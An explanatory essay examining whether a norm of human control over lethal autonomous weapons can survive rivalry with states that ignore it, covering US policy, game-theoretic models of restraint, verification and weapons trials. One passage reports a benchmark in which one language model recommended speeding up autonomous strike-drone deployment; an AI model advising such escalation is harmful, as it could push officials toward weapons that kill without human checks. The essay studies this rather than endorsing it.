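# Whether a norm of human control over weapons can survive military competition with states that ignore it

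## The norm, the objection and what would have to be true for it to hold

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use some, mostly for defence. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a pro-ban essay written after a 2016 United Nations meeting, gives as examples the American Aegis system and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot at incoming missiles. The dispute is over how much further the use of such weapons should go, especially against people. Many governments and campaigners defend a human control norm, the expectation in law, policy or shared practice that a human decides on or effectively controls each use of lethal force.

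The usual objection to this norm is that a military which waits for a person to decide will lose to one that doesn't, so states will either drop the norm or suffer for keeping it. This objection has little to do with whether the norm is moral. Whether it is correct depends on several separate facts about weapons, rivals and governments, which people who make the objection tend to treat as one.

### One strike, three arrangements

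Suppose a soldier sends a small explosive drone against supply trucks on a road behind enemy lines.

A weapon has a human in the loop if it attacks only after a person approves the target. For example, an operator watching a drone's video picks out a truck and approves the attack. Software may then steer the drone through the last few hundred metres, which helps if jamming breaks the radio link close to the target. This is called terminal guidance, and the human is still in the loop because a person has already chosen the truck.

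With a human on the loop, the drone attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. It searches the road, classifies a vehicle as a military truck and begins its dive, and the operator has perhaps a few seconds to call it off. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The drone attacks whatever matches its target description, and its owners find out later what it hit. Jamming can rather easily turn the first arrangement into the second, because the operator's command to stop the attack travels over a radio link that the enemy is trying to block.

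Whether a human is in the loop depends on what the operator selects, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. In the glossary to its autonomy policy, the US Department of Defense lets an operator select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a particular model of tank doesn't count as such a group. So an order to destroy the column on a certain road keeps the human in the loop, while an order to destroy any tank of a given model in a certain valley does not, even though the drone, the sensor and the explosion could be identical. The glossary also classes weapons with a human on the loop as autonomous, because they can select and attack targets without further input.

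Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", and nearly all states at the 2016 meeting adopted it, but they meant different things by it. According to *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the meanings ranged from a commander ordering a kill before launch to a person approving each kill as it happens. The essay gives the example of a robot walking to a military outpost with explosives while the outpost is being turned into a makeshift hospital. If the commander's order is enough, a human controlled that attack, but the stricter meaning requires someone to check the target again before the explosives go off.

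### Who has promised what

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though people often think it does, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A human decision about when, where and why to use the weapon can be enough.

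The directive restricts autonomous weapons mainly by requiring review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three, including two of the same officials, must approve it again before fielding. Several classes of weapon are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons (the Pentagon's term for weapons with a human in the loop) and weapons with a human on the loop that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks and saw no radical change from the 2012 version.

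The Pentagon may have updated the 2023 version of the directive. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On 5 June 2026, however, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and orders yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put in early September. The memorandum requires "controllable" AI, but it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which is closer to a human on the loop than to a human in the loop.

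American targeting doctrine has moved the same way. Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished revision that the military approved in April 2026, and NDTV ran the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That may well be true of what US forces do now, but it goes beyond what the directive requires.

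Other promises are weaker still. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed a US-led political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and about 30 countries have called for a ban. In October 2026, A News reported, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. But a month later, the 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decide by consensus, only extended their talks to 2028 and left open whether the result will be binding. Calling for a rule does not commit a state to accepting it. The ordinary law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons, but no treaty specifically obliges a state to keep a human in the loop.

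Internal promises can also weaken for mundane reasons. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The tenets are in a memo, not an instruction, and the office that teaches them had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects is a small sample, some were at an early stage and not all were weapons. Still, a staff shortage can arise without a foreign rival, so the norm's decline is not enough to show that competition caused it.

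### The objection from its proponents

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, gave an early full statement of the objection in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argued that autonomy would enter weapons step by step, making it hard to draw a line in a treaty, and that the states most likely to build such weapons would be the least likely to accept a ban. They proposed developing standards gradually under the existing laws of war instead, so they were objecting to a prohibition, not to every form of human control.

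Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have since said that the United States "may be compelled" to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, who taught at West Point, applied the argument to self-restraint as well as treaties in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*. They wrote, before the 2023 directive, that states investing heavily in the technology are unlikely to join a ban, and that states that restrain themselves give up something that "could be decisive in a future conflict". By 2026 similar reasoning appeared in official US documents. In NSPM-11 Trump accused unnamed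 competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and according to the new targeting doctrine, fast warfare and adversaries' AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, published a wartime version of the objection in August 2026. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks whether survival will always come before ethics. The bluntest answer in the article came from Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war in Edinburgh, who said that a state under existential threat "will use whatever means possible". On paper, however, Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify the target in the final stages of an interception.

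### Four premises

For the objection to go through in full, all of these have to be true:

1. A force that lets machines choose targets has a large advantage over an otherwise equal force that keeps a human deciding.
2. Rivals will let machines choose targets, whatever other states do.
3. Nobody can detect cheating, or nobody can punish it.
4. States will not bear the loss that comes from keeping the rule alone.

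The large advantage that the objection claims should be measured against a state that uses drones with terminal guidance but keeps a human in the loop. Having drones is an advantage, and terminal guidance may add to it, but neither requires giving up human control. Under the directive, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may even find and track possible targets, rank the ones a person has selected and time the shot. Such a state gives up only letting software choose the target. That should help most where jamming prevents any contact with the weapon, or where targets come too fast for a person to approve each one. Some of the fastest cases are missile defence, which many supporters of the norm would exempt anyway. So the objection needs a large advantage in the remaining cases, chiefly attacks under jamming and attacks by very large numbers of weapons at once.

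The proponents offer little evidence for their claims about rivals. NSPM-11 gives no example of a competitor that has dispensed with human oversight. A rival's reasons for delegating to machines also matter. If China or Russia would do so only because they expect the United States to, restraint on one side could produce restraint on the other, and the objection would be much weaker.

The best statement of the premise about cheating comes from a paper that argues for the other side. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* concedes that a lethal robot that complies may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of code or a switch, which its owner could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards. Blinding lasers and landmines are fairly easy to define, and their use is fairly easy to prove after the event. The one reported case of soldiers killed by fully autonomous drones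 fits this worry, because it rests on the word of a Ukrainian drone engineer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, about a strike some two years earlier. Without his account, outsiders might never have known how those drones chose their targets. But the parties to an agreement need not verify compliance weapon by weapon. A state that delegates on a large scale has to train units, write doctrine and buy equipment for it, and somebody may talk about it, as Kokhanovskyy did.

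The remaining premise is about how willing governments are to bear a loss, not about machines. States often accept military disadvantages for other reasons, such as obeying the law of war. Their willingness presumably depends on the size of the loss and how close they are to defeat, so findings from peacetime budgets or minor wars are a poor guide to a war for survival. Ukraine's ministry rule is some evidence against the premise, and the strike that Kokhanovskyy describes is some evidence for it.

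### Three conclusions

People draw three conclusions from the objection, each of which needs different support: that the norm will collapse, that it will harm those who keep it, and that it is not worth having.

The norm collapses only if all four premises hold. It harms a state that follows it only if breaking it brings a large advantage, rivals take that advantage, no one can punish them, and the state keeps the rule despite the loss. Collapse and harm are therefore alternatives for any one state at any one time, because a government that drops the rule as soon as it hurts cannot also lose the war for having kept it. One can still follow the other if a state keeps the rule too long, then abandons it and finds that it has no autonomous weapons ready.

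The length of that gap would depend on whether the state has a reserve capability, a weapon or function that it builds and keeps ready but does not use unless the enemy does. If a few lines of code are enough for a cheater to switch on autonomy, a state that has kept the rule can install the same switch and respond quickly. It would still need tested software and trained crews, and testing is the expensive part. But a norm against use doesn't forbid that preparation, and the US directive leaves room for it by letting senior officials approve weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

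The conclusion that the norm is not worth having depends on a value judgment as well as the facts. A rule that fails in a few major wars may have spared people in many smaller ones, and a rule that brings a real military disadvantage may still be worth keeping. Two other arguments against the norm do not depend on evidence about military rivalry. Nasu and Korpela argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians, since onboard sensors could suspend an attack when civilians appear and precise weapons need less explosive. If they are right, the norm is a mistake even if every rival follows it. Hoskins calls the human in the loop an illusion, because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine.

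### The replies, and what would test them

Defenders of the norm have four main replies. The first is reciprocity, in which each side keeps a rule because the other does and stops if the other stops, so the threat of retaliation supports restraint. The second is reputation, since a state that breaks its word may find it harder to get allies and future agreements. The third is stigma, which is disapproval of a weapon strong enough to do political damage to any state that uses it, and which can work even without courts or inspectors. The fourth is a state's own interest in control, since commanders want weapons that hit the intended targets and do not start fights that nobody ordered.

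The first three replies dispute the claim that cheating goes unpunished. A state's own interest in control counts against the supposed advantage of delegating decisions to weapons, and gives its rivals a reason to keep control too. Each kind of evidence is relevant to only some of these points.

| Kind of evidence | Premise it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Game-theoretic models | Whether the threat of punishment can sustain restraint, given an assumed advantage from cheating |
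| Trials, simulations and wargames | The size of the advantage |
| Combat | The size of the advantage, and whether armies at war delegate |
| Gas, submarines and city bombing in the world wars | Whether states punish violations, and what losses they bear |
| Bans on blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions | Whether a rule lasts with weak verification and major powers outside it |
| The law on responses to violations | Which punishments a state may lawfully use |
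| Statistics and surveys | Whether restraint depends on the enemy's restraint |
| Chinese and Russian sources | Whether rivals intend to delegate |
| Negotiations | Which limits rivals will accept, and whether anyone could verify them |
| AI developers under competition | Whether organisations bear a loss to keep a limit, by analogy only |

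## Game-theoretic models of mutual restraint

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers can use it to calculate how large an advantage autonomous weapons would have to give for a norm of human control to collapse under competition with states that ignore it, and how likely exposure would have to be to deter a cheater. They cannot use it to work out how large the advantage actually is.

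### The objection as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two rival states each choose between restraining themselves, which here means keeping a human in control of each use of force, and delegating, which means letting machines choose targets. T, for temptation, is the payoff to a state that delegates while its rival restrains itself. R is what each state gets when both restrain themselves, P is what each gets when both delegate, and S is the payoff to a state that restrains itself alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T is greater than R, R is greater than P, and P is greater than S. Here is the payoff to one of the states, with made-up numbers:

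| | Rival restrains itself | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| State delegates | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the rival keeps human control, the state gets 5 by delegating and 3 by not delegating. If the rival delegates, the state gets 1 by delegating and 0 by not delegating. Delegating is therefore better in both cases. The same is true for the rival, so both delegate and get 1, although each would get 3 if both kept human control. This is why someone can believe that everyone would be better off without autonomous weapons and still think that a rule against them is hopeless.

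Most of the objection's premises are already in this table. If delegating brings a large advantage, T is well above R and S is well below P, so the rival will delegate whatever the first state does. The table also includes, less obviously, the premise that states won't bear a loss, because a payoff has to cover everything a government cares about, including the law, its allies and its voters. A government that would rather accept a military loss than break the rule doesn't rank T above R, so it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Only the premise about undetected cheating is missing, because states that play the game once have no later chance to punish cheating.

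### When restraint lasts

Now suppose the two states play the game repeatedly. Both start with restraint, and each delegates permanently once it discovers the other has cheated. Let d, the discount factor, be the weight a state puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. It is below 1 because governments are impatient and the rivalry might end. Let q be the chance that the rival discovers cheating in the period when it happens.

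A state that cheats for one period gains T − R immediately. If the rival discovers this, the cheater gets P instead of R in every later period, and that stream of losses is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Cheating doesn't pay as long as q times the loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives

$$q \ge \frac{(T-R)(1-d)}{d(R-P)}$$

A state that plans to go on cheating until its rival notices faces exactly the same threshold.

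With the payoffs in the table and d = 0.8, q must be at least 0.25, which is not very demanding. At that level, a persistent cheater would go undetected for about four periods on average, and restraint would still be worthwhile. Weak verification therefore supports the objection only if cheating also brings a large advantage.

If T is 20 instead of 5, as it might be if autonomous weapons won wars, q must be at least 2.125. A probability can't exceed 1, so no inspection system can sustain restraint. With the other numbers unchanged, even perfect detection fails once T is above 11. If anything, the model overstates the norm's chances, because a state that has lost the war can't retaliate.

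The result also depends heavily on d. At T = 20, a state with d = 0.9 would keep the rule if its rival had about a 94% chance of discovering cheating in each period. At T = 5, a state with d = 0.5 would keep it only if discovery were certain. A government that expects to lose a war within months has little future to protect, so its d may be close to zero. This formalizes Hoskins's remark about states under existential threat. Retaliation can explain restraint between states that expect a long rivalry, but it explains much less when one of them is about to disappear.

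The derivation assumes permanent retaliation, the harshest threat available in this game. If the victim retaliates for only three periods before returning to restraint, q has to be about 0.51 rather than 0.25. But permanent retaliation is a bad policy if alarms can be false, and outsiders often can't tell how a drone picked its target. If there is a one-in-twenty chance per period that either side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the arrangement will last twenty periods on average even if nobody cheats. A high enough q also doesn't guarantee restraint, because two states that each expect the other to delegate will both delegate, however good their inspectors are.

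### When delegating alone is dangerous

A state that delegates alone does best in a prisoner's dilemma, but in reality it might not, because autonomous weapons could attack friendly forces or start fights that nobody ordered. If such accidents are bad enough, a state would prefer mutual restraint to being the only one that delegates. R is then greater than T, and the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

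Suppose each state gets 4 if both show restraint (R), 3 if it alone delegates (T), 2 if both delegate (P) and 0 if it alone shows restraint (S). Neither state gains by delegating if its rival keeps the rule, but a state that expects its rival to delegate should delegate too, because it then gets 2 instead of 0. Let p be the probability that the state assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraint is worth 4p on average, while delegating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better only if p is greater than 2/3. Two states that both want the rule could therefore end up without it if each is only 60% sure that the other will keep it.

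States need a credible punishment to sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, but mainly need reassurance in a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma can become something like a stag hunt if each side would see the other defect and then defect too, because neither then has a reason to start. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, describes arms races of this kind as trust dilemmas and treats them as relatively common. Stigma could have the same effect. In the first table, T would fall below R if lost allies and public anger took more than 2 off a state's payoff for breaking the rule against a rival that keeps it.

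Autonomous weapons could produce a stag hunt if they are dangerous enough to their owners. The best-known argument about these dangers is in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) by Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, who both favour a ban. They imagine two swarms of these weapons close to each other during a political crisis, with software that must react to signs of attack within a split second. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could set off an exchange before anyone had examined the evidence. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, but people had time to find the mistake because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

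Altmann and Sauer support the idea of a runaway exchange with examples from commerce. In 2011 the pricing software of two Amazon sellers raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped bring down share prices until the stock exchange's circuit breakers suspended trading, a safeguard that two opposing armies would lack. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis* (2020) also forecast significant risks of instability and escalation between the United States and Russia.

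These are analogies and expert judgments, not observations of autonomous weapons in a crisis. They also don't quite establish a stag hunt. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the escalation they describe would not occur against an enemy without autonomous weapons. Swarms that set each other off therefore mostly lower P, the payoff when both sides delegate, and barely change T. A lower P helps restraint in repeated play by making retaliation more frightening. If P falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first table, the required q falls from 0.25 to 0.2. But if P falls below S, the states are playing chicken, in which each wants to be the only one that delegates and may hurry to do so in the hope that the other will back down.

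Accidents can bring the payoff from defecting alone (T) below the payoff from mutual restraint (R) only if they happen even when the enemy has no autonomous weapons. For example, machines might kill their own side's soldiers faster than anyone can intervene. Altmann and Sauer mention this risk as a reason for armies to keep people involved, but they don't estimate how often it would happen.

But speed also shifts the payoffs against restraint. Cheap swarms that attack from many directions are hard to stop, and Altmann and Sauer think this would tempt states to strike first, which would raise T and lower S. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), shrinking reaction times threaten to turn humans in or on the loop into liabilities, which would lower S further. Autonomous weapons can therefore cause some kinds of instability that favour restraint and others that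 undermine it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in a security journal, suggests that the effects of AI on stability may change as knowledge and experience accumulate. If armies learn to prevent most accidents, T will rise past R, and a stag hunt will turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

### Keeping autonomous weapons in reserve

Besides restraint and delegation, a state can keep autonomous weapons in reserve, as the main belligerents of the Second World War did with poison gas.

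If the rule forbids only use, a reserve capability helps keep it stable. In the derivation above, the victim retaliates in the period after it discovers cheating, which it can't do without weapons. A state with a reserve can retaliate with almost no extra delay, but a state without one must first build its weapons while the cheater keeps collecting T. If discovery is certain, then with the numbers from the first table and d = 0.8, restraint survives an extra delay of two periods but not three.

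A state with a reserve also loses less if it is the only one that keeps the rule. In the stag hunt, if a reserve raises S, the payoff for showing restraint when the rival does not, from 0 to 1.5, the chance of the rival's restraint needed to justify a state's own falls from 2/3 to 1/3. This calculation leaves out what both sides pay for weapons they hope not to use, and the arrangement makes sense only while that cost is smaller than the benefit of mutual restraint. The reserve also has to survive the enemy's first attack. If a surprise strike could destroy it, each side has a reason to use its weapons early, and the reserve makes a crisis more dangerous.

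If the rule forbids possession, keeping a secret reserve is itself a violation, but it's very hard to detect when a software switch may be all that separates a banned weapon from a permitted one. Altmann and Sauer think no state would let others inspect the software that runs its weapons. The probability of detection, q, is therefore tiny for a ban on possession. Each side is also strongly tempted to keep a reserve, because it has to worry that the other has one.

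Using a weapon leaves more evidence. Altmann and Sauer propose fitting weapons with "glass boxes", recorders that store the sensor and control data passing between a weapon and its operators. A state under suspicion would give the encrypted records to an international organisation. This could raise q after an attack, but a cheater could leave the recorder out of some weapons, and a government seems unlikely to hand over targeting records during a war.

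Allowing reserves also makes prohibited use somewhat harder to detect, because the training, doctrine and purchases that might otherwise reveal it are then permitted. A reserve helps on balance if faster retaliation matters more than the loss of these clues. That is probably the case when the main concern is a sudden attack, but not when it is a few secret violations each year.

### Inspections that reveal too much

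The models so far treat detection as fixed, but governments partly choose it, since they can let inspectors in. They seldom do, even though a deal could spare both sides the expense of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors also learn other things, including where a state is weak.

In their model one state may secretly arm and the other may monitor it. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the first state stays closed to inspectors, the other detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, using spies and satellites. Write G for what the two states jointly save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, and V for how much better off the first state would be with the new weapon than under punishment. A deal without inspections is possible only if

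$$d[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,G \ge d\lambda V - k$$

This has the same logic as the condition on q. The left side is the cheater's largest possible loss multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because the other state detects it or because the finished weapon reveals it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

If τ is too low, the first state can open itself to inspectors and raise the chance of detection, but what the inspectors learn may also help the monitoring state win a war. Inspections have to be thorough enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and the arms race continues even though both sides would prefer to stop it.

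Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections reveal nothing else of military value, the states can always make a deal, however great the temptation. In the simple game, even perfect detection fails when T = 20. The results differ mainly because R was fixed in that game, whereas the states in Coe and Vaynman's model bargain, so the monitoring state can reward compliance with a better settlement of whatever they are disputing. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state can't arm very much in one period, but they argue that a deal works even if arming is fast and the response is slow, because the monitoring state would have faced the same danger without a deal. This argument fits a state that keeps a reserve better than one that has given up its autonomous weapons to comply.

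Their historical cases are persuasive about the mechanism. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. To confirm the suspension, the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that concealed the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see a huge ship during the years it took to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain refused partly to hide how low its stocks were.

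The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes find ways to verify compliance without exposing weapon designs. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes equipment that told two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. The paper argues that AI systems have no comparable feature that inspectors could measure and independent experts would accept.

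Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but other obstacles were also present, so the figure can't be read as the share of failures that secrecy explains.

Autonomous weapons look hard to limit under Coe and Vaynman's criteria. Inspections have to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to deploy, spread over many sites and similar to things the rule allows, and a targeting program is all of these. Inspecting the program would probably also reveal what the weapon can recognise, and therefore how to hide from it. Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be much easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, and autonomy in weapons is more like a cyber weapon. Another of their examples is more encouraging for the norm. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs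 less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a cheater gains less from each extra weapon. Permitted reserves work similarly, since a secret arsenal is worth less against a rival that has a reserve of its own.

### Racing and reassurance

Better information can do harm even if inspectors never pass on a military secret. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. A team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

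If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. Here e is the teams' enmity, and a higher µ means that skipping precautions does less to improve a team's chances. With µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The two teams would take full precautions, removing the risk, if e fell to 0.5 or µ rose to 2. If safety stands for human control, the risk at full enmity therefore depends on the objection's premise that giving up control brings a large advantage.

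Surprisingly, more information can make disaster more likely. In the example with two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if each team knows its own capability, and it is also 2/3 if both teams know each other's as well. A team takes more risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. In the repeated game, information helped because knowing whether a rival keeps the rule supports restraint. Knowing how close the rival is to overtaking can encourage a race, and an inspector at a drone factory may learn both things.

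Armstrong and colleagues designed the model for a single race with one winner, which suits competition between AI companies better than a long military rivalry. The teams in the model can't punish each other later or agree on a limit. It therefore shows that hostility and extra competitors usually make teams less cautious in a one-off race without an agreement, but not that states can't keep a rule.

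States in a stag hunt have to reassure each other, and a state with a reserve has to convince its rival that it won't use the reserve first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a harder version of this problem, in which the United States might obtain overwhelmingly powerful AI and wants to convince other countries that it wouldn't use the AI to threaten their survival. Spending money now as a sign of good faith doesn't work well, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from looking peaceful. A future penalty for breaking the promise works better, as long as the penalty outweighs the gain. It could be damage to the state's reputation or the loss of assets held by a third party, such as AI chips in a foreign country.

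A penalty that looks large to a state today may look small once that state has become far more powerful, and its next government may want different things. Patell and Guest conclude that promises are very hard to make credible if everyone is certain that one state will dominate, and easier if the rival is unsure about that state's capabilities and intentions. Autonomous weapons should usually be an easier case, unless the weapons prove decisive in war.

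One of their more speculative ideas, the "active shield," closely fits the reserve capability. It is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. If engineers could build a trigger that its owner couldn't fake and its rival could check, a state could be ready to retaliate without threatening a first strike. Nobody has shown how to do this for autonomous weapons. Rivals can misread even ordinary signals. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon revised its autonomy directive to signal restraint, rivals might infer that the United States had discovered new AI capabilities, and speed up their own work.

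### The payoffs nobody has measured

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the conclusions of a game-theoretic model depend on the payoffs chosen for it. The paper used the language model GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 game-theoretic scenarios, then tested other language models on them. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates with a rival state over autonomous strike drones, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma because GPT-5.1 wrote the payoffs that way. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits. These responses are evidence of how the two language models behave, but only weak evidence of how defence ministers would.

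In the catalogue, the risks that involved several parties with strategic choices each fitted about three different games on average. This matters for the norm because it is easy to describe autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken, and a plausible description is not evidence that the game's payoffs are correct.

The payoffs may vary with the weapon and the situation. T is probably higher for a drone under heavy jamming than for one with a good radio link. A rule that exempted missile defence might be more likely to survive in the remaining cases. T and d can also change during a war, so a rule that was stable when the fighting started might fail later.

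Governments also act on the payoffs they believe they face. Even if the risk of accidents makes it a bad idea for one state to delegate alone, two defence ministries that think autonomous weapons will win the next war will behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. They may discover their mistake only after both have delegated.

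## Trials, simulations and wargames

Measuring the military advantage of ignoring the norm would require comparing two equal forces, one that lets software choose its targets and one in which a person approves each target. The best-known trials make other comparisons, usually of a machine's flying or aim with a person's. They still help to show where requiring a human decision would put a military at a disadvantage and where it wouldn't.

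### An AI pilot against a human one

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of a contest between AI pilots flying simulated F-16 fighters. Eight companies had each spent less than a year teaching a program to fight at close range. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), a program from a small Maryland company, Heron Systems, won and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5-0. Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations*, he had watched the earlier heats and tried to evade the program's aggressive attacks, but he never fired a shot.

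Five wins against one pilot is a small sample. A program that beat him only 55% of the time would win five in a row about once in twenty tries. Since he never got a shot off, the program's real advantage was probably much larger, but the conditions favoured it. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* notes that the program had perfect information about both aircraft. In a real fight, it would have to work out the enemy's position from sensors that can fail or be fooled. DARPA officials said during the broadcast that AI was still a long way from replacing pilots in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

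By 2024, a successor to the 2020 software had flown a real aircraft, the X-62A, according to the encyclopedia entry *DARPA AlphaDogfight*. Because safety pilots were aboard, these flights could show that the software can handle real flight, but not how it would fight if no one could take over.

In the AlphaDogfight simulation, Heron's program didn't have to choose a target, because the only other aircraft was the enemy. DARPA planned for software to do the manoeuvring while a pilot supervised several aircraft and handled the strategy. A state could use Heron's program this way and keep a human in the loop, with a person picking out the enemy aircraft and the software fighting it. AlphaDogfight is therefore good evidence that machines can outfly people in some conditions, but it tells us almost nothing about how much military advantage a state would lose by following the norm.

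### Drones that finish the attack alone

Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology cluster, and the defence ministry have tested drones' terminal guidance against moving ground targets. According to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each of the seven companies that took part had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and Brave1 recommended their products for purchase.

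Passing the test is weak evidence that a module is reliable. A module that hits its target with probability h passes with probability h²(3 − 2h), so one that hits 60% of the time passes 65% of the time. If all seven modules had that hit rate, six or more would still pass about 23% of the time. The results are a good reason to buy some modules and test them further, but they don't establish a hit rate. The published scenario also has no jamming and no comparison with pilots steering by hand over the same course, so it doesn't measure how much the modules add where Ukraine needs them most.

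It is also unclear how much the software decided. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that each drone had to "detect and lock onto" a lightly armoured vehicle, but also quotes the ministry's assurance that a human decides whether to use AI. RBC-Ukraine adds that military units will decide when to use the function on a mission. The operator may have marked the vehicle for the drone to follow, or the drone may have picked it out by itself, and the two would look the same on a test range with one target.

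Terminal guidance is compatible with human control, but an army that buys terminal guidance modules in bulk also has much of what it would need to delegate targeting decisions to its weapons later.

### Can a person catch the machine's mistakes?

Waiting for approval is worthwhile only if the approver can tell a good target from a bad one. Hoskins complains that operators defer to machines. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies.

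*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

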